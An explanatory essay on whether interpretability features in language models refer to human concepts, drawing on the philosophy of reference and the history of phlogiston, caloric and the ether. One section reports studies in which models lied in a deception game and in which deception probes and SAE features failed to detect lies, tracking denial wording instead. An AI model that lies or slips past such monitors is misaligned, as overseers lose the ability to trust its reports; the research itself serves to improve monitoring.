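# Judging whether a model's internal features refer to the same things as human concepts

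## What it means to say that a feature stands for a human concept

Interpretability researchers study what happens inside trained neural networks. They look for recurring patterns in a network's internal activity, called features, and name them after things people already have words for. In *Scaling Monosemanticity* (2024), Templeton, Conerly and colleagues extracted millions of features from Claude 3 Sonnet, a language model made by their employer, Anthropic, and named one the Golden Gate Bridge feature. It was most active on text about the bridge, in Japanese, Russian and Greek as well as English, and it also responded to pictures of the bridge. When the researchers set it to ten times its normal maximum, the model began to identify itself as the bridge.

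The claim "this is the model's Golden Gate Bridge feature" involves three things: a pattern of numbers in a computer, the suspension bridge in California that the pattern is supposedly about, and the English label that researchers chose for the pattern. The label could be wrong, because the pattern might be about something else or about nothing. Working out when such a label is right takes both experiment and philosophy.

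Philosophers call the internal pattern the *vehicle* of a representation and what the pattern is about its *content*. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs Philosophy* (Williams, Oldenburg and colleagues, 2025) points out that researchers use the word "feature" for both. An earlier essay, *What the hell is a representation, anyway?*, collects examples. One influential paper describes features as "connected by weights", which can only be true of things inside a network. Another describes neurons as responding to features such as the colour red or a dog's snout, which are in the image. If "feature" means only the internal pattern, then we can ask separately which patterns a network contains and what each of them is about.

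### Finding a pattern and testing it

A language model converts each token (a word or a piece of one) into a long list of numbers, then revises the list in a series of layers. The numbers at a given layer are the model's *activations* there. *Frege in the (Residual) Stream* (Paperno, 2026) gives the typical length of the list as about 4,000. A list of that length is a point in a space of 4,000 dimensions, and we can measure how far the point lies along any *direction* in that space. Many researchers work on the assumption that networks store meaningful properties as directions. A *feature* is a pattern in the activations, usually a direction, that researchers treat as one meaningful item, though some doubt that there is a single correct way to divide a network into such items.

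A researcher who knows what property to look for can train a *probe*, a simple classifier that learns from examples with and without the property to detect it in the model's activations. A successful probe shows that the activations contain this information but, as Paperno stresses, not that the model uses it.

A *sparse autoencoder*, or SAE, needs no such list of properties in advance. It is a second network that learns to rewrite each activation vector $x$ as a sum of a few items from a large dictionary of directions:

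$$\hat{x} = b + \sum_i f_i(x)\, d_i$$

Here $d_i$ is the direction belonging to dictionary item $i$, $f_i(x)$ is how active that item is (zero or more), and $b$ is a constant. In the version that Templeton and colleagues used, training minimises the average of

$$\|x-\hat{x}\|^2 + \lambda \sum_i f_i(x)\,\|d_i\|$$

The first term is the reconstruction loss, which grows as the rewritten vector departs from the original. The second is the sparsity penalty, which grows with the total activity, scaled by $\lambda$, so that training favors few active items. Each item's activity is multiplied by the length of $d_i$ because otherwise the SAE could lower the penalty by shrinking its activity and lengthening its directions to compensate. The largest of the three SAEs had about 34 million items. In all three, fewer than 300 were active on an average token, and the sum recovered at least 65% of the variation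 in the activations.

The formula has no term for bridges or any other concept. Training rewards reconstruction and sparsity, and *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (2026) treats recovering a particular structure as a separate goal, which researchers have to check for themselves in a language model. *Feature Superposition in Neural Networks* (2026) adds that researchers need further evaluation to identify a sparse autoencoder's active items with the model's own features. Afterwards, a person or another model reads the passages on which an item is most active and proposes a phrase as its label.

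Researchers test whether a model uses a pattern by changing the feature's activity and observing the output. *Steering* raises or lowers that activity, for instance by adding a multiple of the feature's direction to the activations, and *ablation* removes it. The label gains support if the output changes in the way the label implies and a random direction of the same length has no such effect.

Templeton and colleagues tested the bridge feature in two ways. They had another model, Claude 3 Opus, score roughly a thousand passages on which the feature was active, from 0 (irrelevant to the label) to 3 (a clean match). Passages with strong activity tended to score high, while weak activity also occurred on passages about other tourist attractions and similar bridges. They then steered the model with the feature, which made it identify itself as the bridge. They found it harder to measure whether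 the feature responds every time the bridge comes up, so they did only a basic check on the opening sentence of the bridge's Wikipedia article in several languages.

### Concept, description and reference

The entry on concepts in OECS, an online encyclopedia of cognitive science, defines a concept as a mental representation that refers to things in the world and that people can recombine in deliberate thought. Some philosophers think of concepts as abilities or abstract meanings, but Margolis and Laurence (2023), in *Concepts*, describe the mental-representation view as the default in cognitive science. This view also makes human concepts easier to compare with a model's features, because it treats both as internal states that may be about something.

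*Reference* is the relation between a representation and what it is about. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reference* (2003) says that concepts, mental maps and pictures can refer, as words do, so it is at least coherent to ask what a feature refers to. The *extension* of a word, concept or feature is the set of all things it applies to. For example, the extension of "dog" is every past, present and future dog. A *description* is what someone believes about the thing, such as that it is "a loyal animal that barks".

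Two different descriptions can have the same referent, as the German logician Gottlob Frege showed in 1892. "The morning star" describes a bright body seen before sunrise, and "the evening star" describes one seen after sunset, but both are the planet Venus. The descriptions still differ in meaning, since "the morning star is the evening star" reports a discovery in astronomy, while "the morning star is the morning star" is uninformative. It also seems possible for the same description to have different referents. OECS cites a thought experiment of Hilary Putnam's about two thinkers who are exactly alike inside. One lives among rivers of H₂O, the other among rivers of a different substance that looks and behaves like it. Each thinks about the local substance, so they are thinking about different things.

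People can be badly wrong about a thing and still be thinking about it. Someone who believes that arthritis occurs in muscles has a false belief about arthritis, which is a disease of the joints. OECS therefore distinguishes the concept, which refers to the thing, from the person's *conceptions*, which are the information they hold about the thing and use to recognise it.

This is a problem for the easy way of checking a label, which is to compare descriptions. *Position* (2025), a paper in favour of using SAEs to discover unknowns, treats concepts as natural-language descriptions. That is practical because people can write descriptions down and score them. But a model might link a feature to quite different information from what a person has in mind and still have a feature for the same thing. A description might also fit every passage anyone has looked at even though the feature is about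 something else.

### Four possible verdicts

Suppose researchers find a feature in a model and label it "coffee". Four things could be true of it. The examples below are invented, and the four-way division is an inference from the philosophy of reference that is not in common use among interpretability researchers.

In a case of shared reference, a feature is active when a text is about coffee, whether the text says "espresso", "Kaffee" or "a cup of joe", and inactive when the text is about Java the programming language. The model may associate coffee mainly with offices and a farmer mainly with hillsides, but the model's feature and the farmer's concept still refer to the same drink.

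In a case of *misrepresentation*, the feature refers to coffee but sometimes responds incorrectly. It activates on a passage about roasted chicory, which is also dark, bitter and served hot, and fails to activate on a mention of a "flat white".

The feature divides drinks differently from the concept of coffee. It is active for coffee, tea, maté and cola, and inactive for decaffeinated coffee. It accurately tracks a real category, drinks that contain caffeine. The researchers gave it the wrong name because most of the passages they read happened to be about coffee.

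Reference failure occurs when a feature refers to nothing. Many historians and philosophers would say this of "phlogiston", a word from a discarded theory of burning. For example, six of the ten passages that activate a feature most strongly might be about coffee by chance. Over a larger sample, the feature responds to fragments of web addresses, parts of legal clauses and the occasional recipe, which have nothing in common, and the rest of the model doesn't use it in any systematic way.

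It is hard to say what a feature stands for because the same record of activity can fit more than one answer. The feature that responds to coffee and to chicory could be a coffee feature that errs on chicory, or an accurate feature for coffee-or-chicory. *Use and usability* (Baker, Lange and colleagues, 2026) describes the same problem for the brain, using a hypothetical region that responds identically to faces and to electrical outlets that look like faces. If representing something only means carrying information about it, the region represents "face or face-like object" and is never mistaken. Its responses to outlets count as errors only once we specify what the response is for, such as recognising other people. Correlation alone therefore cannot account for misrepresentation. Something else has to determine what the feature is about, and the candidates are what caused the feature to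 arise, which description fits it, and what job it does in the network.

The bridge feature is a real example of this difficulty. Templeton and colleagues offer several explanations for its weak activity on other San Francisco landmarks, including low confidence that the bridge is present, interference between directions that are not quite perpendicular, and a slightly inaccurate label. On the four-way division, the first would be compatible with shared reference, the second would be misrepresentation, and the third would suggest a different division. They do not choose between these explanations, and they could not have done so from the record of activations alone.

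### Why the verdict matters

It matters little whether a bridge feature tracks the bridge itself or something that usually occurs with it, but developers also want features and probes that detect when a model is lying. Probes take little extra compute because they reuse activations that the model computes anyway, and according to *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (2026), companies already use them to monitor for misuse. A monitor has to work on cases that its builders never saw. *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini* (2026) reports that probes for Google's models perform poorly on long inputs and conversations with many turns. A "deception" direction that actually tracks something else will fail when that other thing no longer occurs with deception.

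Al Zami, Shanaz and colleagues (2026) found an example of this in *The Geometry of Lies*. They had models play deceptive and honest characters, averaged the activations for each group, and took the difference as a deception direction. They then tested such directions on a set of lies in which a model denies knowing the answer to a hazardous question that it does know. For Llama-3.3-70B-Instruct, 125 of the 139 lies were denials of knowledge, so a rule that only checks whether the reply denies knowledge would rank a random lie above a random honest answer about 92% of the time. To remove differences in wording, they kept only the replies that read exactly "I do not know the answer," which left 78 lies and 112 honest replies. At the model's middle layer, none of the role-play directions then did better than random directions can. On lies of this kind, the directions had mostly been tracking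 the wording of a denial. They seem to divide replies differently from the human concept of deception, in a way that doesn't help catch a liar who words a denial just as an honest speaker would.

A second direction, derived from the contrast between questions the model could answer and questions nobody could, did better. It distinguished the identical sentences on two of four models, narrowly on a third, and not on the last. The failure was therefore specific to particular directions, and is only weak evidence about whether models contain anything that tracks lying.

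*Rift* (2026) reports that a probe trained only on English lies picked out lies perfectly in Russian, Chinese, Spanish and German, and that a detector built on one family of models worked on two others. Translation changes every word, so the first result counts against the simplest verbal explanation, that the probe detects particular words. But translation is a weaker test than using identical replies, because denials keep their meaning when translated and the probe could be detecting denials instead of lies.

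Labels can also mislead because a feature labelled "deception" may not be active when the model itself deceives. In *The Secret Agenda*, DeLeeuw, Sharma and colleagues (2025) put models in a game that rewarded lying about which side they were on. SAE features with labels such as "deception and betrayal" mostly stayed inactive while the models lied, and turning more than a hundred deception-related features up or down did not stop the lies, although turning down a banana feature did stop talk of bananas. The study is small and preliminary, and it leaves open whether the labels were bad or the lying was spread over too many features to find. Some of these features may also refer to deception as a topic. Templeton and colleagues warned about their own deception features that knowing about lies, being able to lie and actually lying differ. A feature for deception in stories and news reports could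 be labelled correctly and still not help a monitor detect the model's own deception.

### Two neighbouring questions

Whether a feature refers to something is a separate question from whether a chatbot's words do. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy outlines a causal theory of names, on which a speaker who knows almost nothing about the physicist Richard Feynman can still refer to him by borrowing the name from earlier speakers. If a chatbot can borrow words in the same way, its word "coffee" refers to coffee whatever its features are like. A network that sorts photographs might also have an excellent feature for coffee without using words.

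Even if a feature refers to something, the model may not understand it. OECS allows that the internal spaces of language models may reflect structure in the world, such as the relations between colours, but denies that this implies understanding. Someone who thinks language models understand nothing could still accept that the bridge feature is about the bridge.

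## Phlogiston, caloric and the ether: did the old words refer?

A feature can respond sensibly to every passage researchers have read and still refer to nothing. Scientists have been in a similar position with some of their own words. In the eighteenth and nineteenth centuries, they explained burning by phlogiston, heat by caloric and light by the ether. They made good predictions with all three, but scientists today believe that none of these things exists. Words such as "phlogiston" and "electron", which name unobserved things that a theory posits, are called *theoretical terms*. Philosophers still disagree about whether the discarded terms referred to anything, and several of their disagreements also apply to features.

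### What phlogiston explained

Early in the eighteenth century the German chemist Georg Ernst Stahl taught that everything that burns contains a substance, phlogiston, which escapes during burning. Metals contained it too. Many metals turn to a dull powder when someone heats them in air. Chemists called the powder a *calx* and the process calcination. On Stahl's theory, the calx is what remains of a metal after its phlogiston has gone:

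$$\text{metal} = \text{calx} + \text{phlogiston}$$

Heating a calx with something rich in phlogiston should therefore give the metal back. Smelters had long done this with charcoal, and Stahl could now explain why it worked. Later chemists extended the theory to breathing and to the effect of plants on air.

| Observation | Explanation by phlogiston | Explanation today |
|---|---|---|
| Charcoal burns almost completely away | It is nearly all phlogiston, which escapes | Its carbon combines with oxygen and leaves as a gas |
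| A candle goes out in a closed jar | The air in the jar can take up no more phlogiston | The flame has used up too much of the oxygen |
| A metal heated in air turns to calx | The metal gives up phlogiston | The metal combines with oxygen |
| Calx heated with charcoal turns to metal | Phlogiston passes from the charcoal to the calx | Carbon takes the oxygen out of the calx |
| Animals make air unfit to breathe, and plants restore it | Animals add phlogiston to the air, and plants remove it | Animals take in oxygen, and plants give it off in sunlight |

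Stahl's followers, the phlogiston chemists, were right that burning, calcination and breathing are processes of one kind, and that smelting and the action of plants reverse them. Chemists still believe this, but they now explain the first three processes by the uptake of oxygen instead of the release of phlogiston.

In 1774 the English chemist Joseph Priestley heated the red calx of mercury and collected a gas, now known as oxygen, in which a candle burned with an unusually strong flame. He believed that air supports burning by taking up phlogiston, so he concluded that this gas had very little phlogiston to begin with and called it "dephlogisticated air".

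Metals get heavier when they turn to calx, which was a problem for the theory because they were supposed to be losing phlogiston. The French chemist Antoine Lavoisier explained the gain without phlogiston, by saying that the metal absorbs a part of the air he named oxygen. Chang's *The Hidden History of Phlogiston* (2010) recounts that a few phlogiston chemists responded by giving phlogiston negative weight, while others accepted that the metal absorbs something but held that it also gives off phlogiston. One of them, Richard Kirwan, proposed that the metal absorbs water or "fixed air" (carbon dioxide). Experiments counted against his proposal, and he eventually gave up phlogiston theory.

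Priestley meanwhile made a successful prediction. By 1783 he thought that "inflammable air", the gas now called hydrogen, was phlogiston itself. If so, a calx heated in this gas should absorb it and become metal. He focused sunlight through a large lens onto lead calx in a vessel of inflammable air, and metallic lead appeared. Lavoisier replied that the calx must have lost oxygen, which combined with the inflammable air to make water. Priestley had done the experiment over water, so he could not have noticed any new water. When he repeated it over mercury, he found some water.

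Henry Cavendish, another English chemist, then changed the theory to fit. In his version of 1784, hydrogen is water with added phlogiston and oxygen is water deprived of phlogiston. Writing $W$ for water and $P$ for phlogiston, and ignoring proportions:

$$\text{hydrogen} = W + P, \qquad \text{oxygen} = W - P$$

In Cavendish's account, hydrogen and oxygen together make water because the hydrogen supplies the phlogiston that the oxygen lacks. Adding oxygen to a metal amounts to adding water and removing phlogiston, and the added water makes the calx heavier than the metal. Cavendish saw that it would be difficult to decide by experiment between this account and Lavoisier's, and he kept to phlogiston because it "explains all phenomena, at least as well as Mr. Lavoisier's".

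Lavoisier's theory also had errors, which Chang thinks most later writers pass over. Lavoisier believed that oxygen makes acids acidic, and chose its name to mean "acid-generator". Hydrochloric acid contains no oxygen, but he was so sure someone would extract oxygen from it that he listed what would be left, the "muriatic radical", among the elements. He also thought that the heat of a fire comes from a fluid, caloric, which oxygen gas releases as it condenses. This doesn't explain why gunpowder, whose oxygen is in a solid, burns well without oxygen gas, or why burning carbon gives out heat even though it produces a gas. Chang concludes that it is hard to say which theory fitted the evidence better. Some historians object that the phlogiston chemists never shared a single system, so it is unfair to compare Lavoisier's system with Cavendish's, the best of many versions. Even so, the theory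 that replaced phlogiston also relied on a substance that scientists no longer believe in.

### Caloric and the ether

Caloric was supposed to be a fluid whose particles repel one another. It therefore spreads from hot bodies, which have more of it, to cold ones, and a body that takes it in expands. The French mathematician Pierre-Simon Laplace used the theory to correct a famous mistake about sound. Isaac Newton had calculated the speed of sound from the pressure $P$ and density $\rho$ of the air, assuming that its temperature stays constant as a sound wave passes:

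$$v = \sqrt{P/\rho}$$

The answer is about 15% too low. Laplace reasoned that compressing air brings out caloric hidden in it and so warms it, and that sound compresses air too quickly for the warmth to escape. Warm air resists compression more strongly, and the wave travels faster:

$$v = \sqrt{\gamma P/\rho}$$

Here $\gamma$ is the heat needed to warm air at constant pressure divided by the heat needed at constant volume. It is about 1.4, which raises the predicted speed by about 18%. Physicists still use this formula but now explain heat by the energy of moving particles. Caloric was supposed to be conserved, but in 1798 Count Rumford reported that boring a cannon produced heat for as long as the boring continued. In 1850 Rudolf Clausius replaced the conservation of heat with the conservation of energy.

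The ether was supposed to fill space and carry light as air carries sound. Its great success came from Augustin Fresnel's theory that light is a wave. Siméon Denis Poisson, who was sceptical, worked out that if the theory was right, the shadow of a small round disc should have a bright spot at its centre. François Arago tried the experiment and found the spot. Physicists later came to describe light as a wave in the electromagnetic field, and Einstein's special theory of relativity does not require a medium for light to travel through.

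### The argument from successful theories that were wrong

Scientific realists believe that successful theories are at least roughly true. Hilary Putnam argued that otherwise the success of science would be a miracle. Realists also hold that when a theory succeeds, it is reasonable to infer that its central terms refer. In *A Confutation of Convergent Realism*, Laudan (1981) used historical examples to argue that this inference is unsafe. He counts a theory as successful if it has worked well, for instance by explaining many things and leading to confirmed predictions. By that standard, the ether theories were among the most successful of their time. The physicist James Clerk Maxwell thought the ether was better confirmed than any other theoretical entity. Laudan lists a dozen successful theories whose central terms, as far as anyone can now tell, referred to nothing. They include the theories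 of phlogiston, caloric and the optical ether.

A theory can also fail when its central terms do refer, because having a word for a real thing doesn't guarantee saying true or useful things about it. Atoms exist, but eighteenth-century atomic chemistry did so badly that most chemists gave it up. Most geologists likewise rejected Alfred Wegener's theory of moving continents for some thirty years, although continents do move.

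Realists could make the weaker claim that only some of a successful theory's terms refer. Laudan answers that this gives up too much, because realists wanted success to support the whole theory, including its deepest assumptions. If success supports only unspecified parts of a theory, nobody can tell from its success alone whether a given term refers.

Many readers took Laudan to be arguing by induction: most successful theories of the past were wrong, so present ones probably are too. An argument of that kind depends on how we count theories, and Laudan's own estimate of six successful theories that failed to refer for every one that referred is a guess. In 2011 the philosopher James Ladyman restated the case as an argument from counterexamples, which needs no counting:

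1. A theory is approximately true only if its central theoretical terms refer.
2. Some mature theories made successful new predictions although their central terms referred to nothing.
3. Therefore some mature theories made successful new predictions without being approximately true.
4. Therefore a theory can have this kind of success without approximate truth and without central terms that refer.

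If something other than truth explains success in these cases, it might also explain success in others, and the appeal to miracles loses its force. One clear case is enough for the second premise. Requiring new predictions also removes the weaker items from Laudan's list, such as the four humours of medicine. The cases of bright spots and the speed of sound meet this requirement, and Ladyman argues that phlogiston does too.

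The argument is valid, so a realist has to reject a premise. Hardin and Rosenberg (*In defense of convergent realism*, 1982) suggest that a theory could be roughly true even if its central terms don't refer, or that the old terms referred after all. Stathis Psillos holds that "ether" did refer. Structural realists concede that phlogiston, caloric and the ether were not real, but say that science kept the theories' account of how things are related.

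The same argument applies to language models. A model that predicts text extremely well must be doing something right, but its success doesn't show that any particular feature inside it refers to anything. To show that, researchers need evidence about the feature itself.

### What the words might have referred to

The dispute continues partly because two natural tests of reference give different results for these words. On a causal test, a term refers to whatever caused people to introduce or use it, so "phlogiston" refers to whatever caused the flames that Stahl was trying to explain. On a descriptive test, a term refers to whatever fits its description, so "phlogiston" refers to nothing, because nothing leaves a burning metal in the way that phlogiston was supposed to.

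Rivat (2025), in *How Theoretical Terms Effectively Refer*, argues that "phlogiston" failed to refer, and that chemists could have suspected this at the time. They had good evidence that burning involves an exchange of some substance, and could justifiably have spoken of a "principle of combustion" if they had left open whether the burning body gives it off or takes it in. But they described phlogiston as given off, which they had not established. Rivat also mentions that phlogiston was commonly assumed to be lighter than air, which explained the gain in weight but could not be tested independently. This second criticism doesn't apply to Cavendish, who explained the gain by water, but the first does, because he still thought phlogiston left the metal.

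Others think that phlogiston was hydrogen. Hricko (2017), in *Scientific Rationality*, points out that several leading phlogiston chemists said so, and that the identification was fairly well established by the early nineteenth century. Hydrogen burns, and it turns calx to metal as Priestley predicted. But metals do not contain hydrogen that escapes when they turn to calx. If Priestley's word referred to hydrogen, he had a real substance in his vessel but was wrong about where else to find it. Hricko concludes that chemists were rational to drop phlogiston and would also have been rational to keep it, which would make the word's survival partly a matter of choice.

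The chemist Fathi Habashi proposed in 2006 that phlogiston was the electron. A metal that turns to calx does lose electrons to oxygen, so this candidate at least moves in the right direction. *Polemic History Phlogiston Theory Electron Transfer Voltage*, a response to Habashi, objects that the amount of phlogiston would have to depend on voltage as well as on the number of electrons:

$$\text{phlogiston} = n \times F \times E$$

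where $n$ is the number of electrons, $F$ is a constant that converts it to electric charge, and $E$ is the voltage. Two reactions that each transfer one electron could then involve very different amounts of phlogiston. The product on the right is an energy. Some chemists who accepted oxygen had in fact kept phlogiston for what we would now call energy, so on this reading the word would refer to something that is not a substance at all.

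Lewowicz (2011) argues in *The term phlogiston and the notion of "failure to refer"* that "phlogiston" fails to refer only on a very narrow realist theory of reference. On Lewowicz's view, referring to something requires being able to have thoughts about it. In this broad sense, people can also refer to fictional characters. The view accounts for how chemists could talk to each other about phlogiston, but it doesn't help someone who wants to know whether a vessel contained any.

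"Dephlogisticated air" is a harder case still. Priestley collected it and could plainly see its effects on a flame, so it seems hard to deny that he was talking about oxygen. Yet the phrase means air with its phlogiston removed, and if phlogiston doesn't exist, no air fits that description. Philip Kitcher's solution is that whether the phrase refers to oxygen varies from one use to another.

The best candidate for what "ether" referred to is the electromagnetic field, which carries light and its energy. Rivat rejects Psillos's argument for this because Maxwell's ether was a mechanical medium made of molecules, and the field is neither mechanical nor made of molecules. If we leave those properties out of the description, it also fits quite different things, including a space-time containing photons. Rivat thinks nineteenth-century physicists had good evidence for light waves, whose effects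 they could measure at large scales, but none for the fine structure of a medium.

Heat is not a conserved fluid, so the word "caloric" seems to refer to nothing. Votsis, in *Concept and Feature Change in Scientific and Deep Neural Net Representations* (2025), calls it only "seemingly empty". Caloric theorists said that adding caloric to a body raises the pressure inside it and makes it expand. If we replace "caloric" with "kinetic energy", and repulsion between particles with collisions between them, this claim is roughly right. So caloric theorists had found a true relation between heating, pressure and expansion, but that alone doesn't settle whether "caloric" referred to kinetic energy.

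### The charge of hindsight

All these verdicts rely on present-day chemistry and physics. Historians call it *whiggish* to write about the past as if it were steady progress towards current beliefs. Chang complains that commentators find a mistake in the phlogiston theory without asking whether Lavoisier got the same point right. Laudan similarly complains that realists remember mainly the old theories that resemble today's. But his list depends on hindsight too, as he acknowledges when he calls the terms non-referring "by present lights". He can defend this by saying that he adopts the realists' confidence in current science to show what follows from it.

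Hricko (2016), in *How and How Not to Be Whiggish About 'Phlogiston'*, tries to separate fair uses of hindsight from unfair, "whiggish" ones. On this account, what a theoretical term refers to depends on the operations scientists used to identify it. Priestley and Cavendish could make, collect and burn inflammable air, so we can say that "phlogiston" sometimes referred to hydrogen without distorting the past. They had no procedure for identifying free electrons, so it is whiggish to say that the word referred to electrons. We still need modern chemistry to say that the gas was hydrogen, but the chemists' own procedures determine which gas we are asking about. Kim (2008), in *The 'Instrumental' Reality of Phlogiston*, gives some support to this approach from French chemistry, where phlogiston was as real as any other substance partly because chemists obtained it through material operations.

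Rivat worries that current theories may themselves turn out to be badly mistaken, which would undermine the verdicts on old terms that we base on them. He therefore wants a test that scientists could have applied at the time, namely whether they could specify the supposed thing within the range of conditions where the theory had proved accurate. This lowers the risk of error but can't remove it. In a later article on writing history, Chang argues that we cannot entirely avoid judging the past from the present, though we can choose what kind of present-centred history to write.

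### How far the comparison with features goes

Votsis is unusual in directly comparing conceptual change in science with changes in the features of neural networks. He says some scientific concepts are empty, while others refer but have the wrong extension. Ancient astronomers counted the Sun and Moon as planets (false positives) and left out the Earth (a false negative), and later astronomers corrected both errors. Votsis suggests that machine-learning researchers could do the same deliberately, widening or narrowing the set of things a feature applies to. He doubts that features can be empty, since they are measurable by definition, but thinks they can be "mistargeted", measuring something other than what people intended.

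By "features" he mostly means the variables in a dataset, or new variables that an algorithm computes from them. His reason for doubting that features fail to refer doesn't apply to a model's internal features. Researchers can always measure how active an SAE feature is, but they are measuring something inside the network, and it may not refer to anything outside.

The other works discussed here are about words and theories, so the rest of the comparison is an inference from them. A language model resembles a successful theory in that it predicts well as a whole and contains items that contribute to its predictions. People then describe what each item is about in a vocabulary the model was not built from, much as modern chemists do with phlogiston. This can go wrong because a researcher determined to find a human concept for a feature can usually find one that fits some of its activity, as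 hydrogen and electrons each fit part of what chemists said about phlogiston. Rivat's test suggests giving a feature a label no more specific than the evidence so far supports. If nobody has checked a "coffee" feature on tea, the feature may represent hot drinks in general.

Unlike the old words, features have no speakers. Priestley could point at a vessel and intend to talk about whatever was inside it, even if he was wrong about what it was. Causal accounts of reference often use such intentions to explain how a word comes to refer to a thing, and Lewowicz requires a speaker who can have thoughts about that thing. The researcher who labels a feature has intentions, but they concern the label. If a feature refers, something else has to connect it to its referent, such as its training history or how the rest of the network uses it.

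Researchers who study models have a compensating advantage, because they can ablate a feature and run the same input again to see whether the feature contributed to a success. Philosophers can't remove the idea of the ether from Fresnel's mind and see whether he still arrives at the wave theory of light, so they have to reread his work and argue about which assumptions it needed. An ablation can show that the model uses a feature, but researchers still have to work out what the feature refers to.

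Finally, the standard of comparison is less secure for features than for phlogiston. Chemists judge phlogiston by a theory that explains far more than Stahl's did, whereas researchers judge features by everyday concepts such as deception, which nobody has tested in that way and which may be vague or mistaken. Suppose an ancient astronomer, who counted the Sun and Moon as planets but not the Earth, inspected a network that had learned the structure of the solar system and found a feature that was active for Jupiter, Mars and the Earth but never for the Sun or Moon. The astronomer would call it a planet feature that misclassifies the Earth, the Sun and the Moon, although it classifies all three correctly.

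## The causal test: what brought the feature into being

The astronomer who counted the Moon as a planet had many false beliefs about planets but could still talk about Jupiter. In the 1970s the American philosophers Saul Kripke and Hilary Putnam explained this by arguing that what a word refers to depends more on its history than on what its users believe. Features have histories too, so we might be able to use their account to work out what features refer to without deciding whether a model has beliefs.

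### How a word keeps its referent

On the Kripke–Putnam account, a word comes to refer in three steps:

1. Someone introduces the word, typically while in contact with a sample. A chemist holding a lump of metal might say "let's call this stuff platinum".
2. Other people learn the word from the first user, intending to use it for the same thing, and pass it on.
3. Someone at the far end of this chain uses the word and refers to whatever the first user named, even without being able to describe it correctly.

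Hoefer and Martí, in *Realism, Reference & Perspective*, give examples of words that kept their referents although people were badly wrong about them. Everything Europeans believed about platinum when they first named it would also have fitted palladium, but the metal they had was platinum. Early dinosaur researchers thought that Megalosaurus was amphibious, walked on four legs and grew up to 22 metres long, but it lived on land, walked on two legs and reached about 6 metres. J. J. Thomson, who discovered the electron, would have said that electrons always have a definite position, which physicists now deny. It seems right to say that these people were talking about real things and had false beliefs about them.

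On a simple causal test, "phlogiston" refers to whatever caused Stahl's flames. Philosophers of science often attribute this test to Kripke and Putnam, but Raatikainen, in *Theories of Reference and the Philosophy of Science*, says they never held it. In their account, the causal links run from earlier speakers to later ones, and the first speaker may pick out the referent by a description alone. For example, astronomers could name Neptune as the planet that disturbs the orbits of other planets before anyone had seen it. Features have no speakers who pass them on, so the simpler test is the one we can apply to them directly.

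### Making reference too easy

Hardin and Rosenberg used causal reasoning to argue that "ether" may have referred to something real. The electromagnetic field plays the causal role that physicists assigned to the ether, so we can say that the word referred to the field and that the physicists were wrong only about what the field is like.

Laudan replied in 1984 that this makes reference too easy. If a term refers to whatever actually causes the thing it was meant to explain, then almost every term in a serious theory refers, however mistaken the theory is. Aristotle explained the fall of a stone by its natural place and Newton explained it by gravity, so on this view they were talking about the same thing. We could also find out what a theory refers to without looking at what it claims.

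Later critics usually illustrate the problem with phlogiston. Fires need oxygen, so on the simple test "phlogiston" refers to oxygen. Hoefer and Martí describe the worry that decades of scientific debate would then have been nonsense without the participants knowing it.

Raatikainen answers that chemists never introduced "phlogiston" by contact with a sample. The word is more like "Jack the Ripper", which means roughly "whoever committed these murders". If a different person had committed each murder, there would have been no Jack the Ripper. "Phlogiston" similarly meant something like "the substance given off in burning", and no substance fits that description. This answer saves the Kripke–Putnam account by making the word's reference depend on a description.

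The same answer doesn't work for features, because nobody introduces a feature with a description. Every feature has some cause in training, even a useless one that responds to bits of web addresses, legal clauses and recipes. If a feature refers to whatever caused it, then almost no feature can fail to refer. A causal test for features therefore needs another condition that the cause must meet.

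### Which kind the sample belongs to

Even contact with a good sample doesn't settle what a speaker has named. Someone who points at a Siberian tiger is also pointing at a tiger, a feline and a mammal. Philosophers call this the *qua* problem, from the Latin for "as", because the speaker has to name the animal as a member of one of these kinds.

Michael Devitt and Kim Sterelny concede that the first speaker must have some general category in mind, such as "animal". That rules out naming the stripes, but it raises the question of how "animal" got its referent. If introducing a term always requires an earlier description, it is hard to see how the first terms were introduced. Children also learn "dog" before they learn "animal".

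A purely causal solution starts from the properties the speaker notices. Suppose someone coins a word while looking at a cat, having noticed its whiskers, shape and way of hunting. These properties occur together because of the animal's genes and ancestry. Marion Godman, Antonella Mallozzi and David Papineau call a property *super-explanatory* if it explains a kind's other properties and why they occur together. Being a mammal explains some of what the speaker noticed, while being a cat explains nearly all of it, so the new word refers to cats. To name animals in general, the speaker would need a more varied sample, whose shared properties come from being animals.

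This solution also allows for terms that fail to refer. People accused of witchcraft were real, and their accusers met them, but they shared no property that explained their other properties, so "witch" refers to nothing. The useless feature described above would fail to refer for the same reason, since nothing explains what its causes have in common. The solution is incomplete, because a brief stage in a cat's life would affect the speaker in the same way as the whole cat does, so it doesn't settle which of the two "cat" refers to. It also still relies on descriptions for highly theoretical terms such as "phlogiston".

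This work is about words, and extending the idea to features is an inference, but it gives researchers something to check. If a feature responds to espresso, instant coffee and decaffeinated coffee, the best explanation is that they are all coffee. If it responds to espresso, tea and cola, the better explanation is that they all contain caffeine. The variety of the sample matters more than its size, so a thousand passages about espresso would leave the question open.

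### What formed the feature, and what makes it active

Under the causal test, a feature could refer either to what formed it in training or to whatever makes it active now. Suppose that texts about coffee formed a feature that is now active on both coffee and chicory. On the first reading, its activity on chicory is an error. This reading is more plausible because it allows for misrepresentation, whereas on the second a feature can never be wrong, but it is also much harder to test.

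The present causes of a feature's activity are not obvious either. *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026) points out that the passages researchers read to label an SAE feature show where it is active, but not which part of the input activates it. A feature might be active at the word "cup" because "espresso" came three words earlier.

*Causal Interpretation of Sparse Autoencoder Features in Vision* (2025) describes the same difficulty with images. Some features are active on scattered image patches with no obvious connection. Its method works backwards through the network from the feature's activity, scoring each patch by how much it contributed. Researchers can then label the feature by the patches that caused its activity instead of the patches where it was active.

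Such methods trace causes back only as far as the input. With a language model, the causal chain goes back further, from the word "coffee" to the person who wrote it and to the drink that person had in mind. A feature at the end of this chain could be about the word or the drink, and we can't tell which from the chain alone. It is easier to tell if the feature responds to several quite different inputs. The texts and photographs that activate the Golden Gate Bridge feature share no string of letters, but the bridge helped cause all of them.

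### Training in place of naming

In *Making AI Intelligible*, Cappelen and Dever (2021) try to adapt Kripke's account to neural networks. In their main example, a bank's network called SmartCredit gives a customer, Lucie, a credit score of 550, and the bank refuses her a mortgage. Lucie asks what makes that number an assessment of her creditworthiness. Cappelen and Dever think the answer lies in how the network is related to people and to its environment. They think she won't find it by studying the network's internal calculations, just as nobody learns why a banknote is valuable by examining its fibres.

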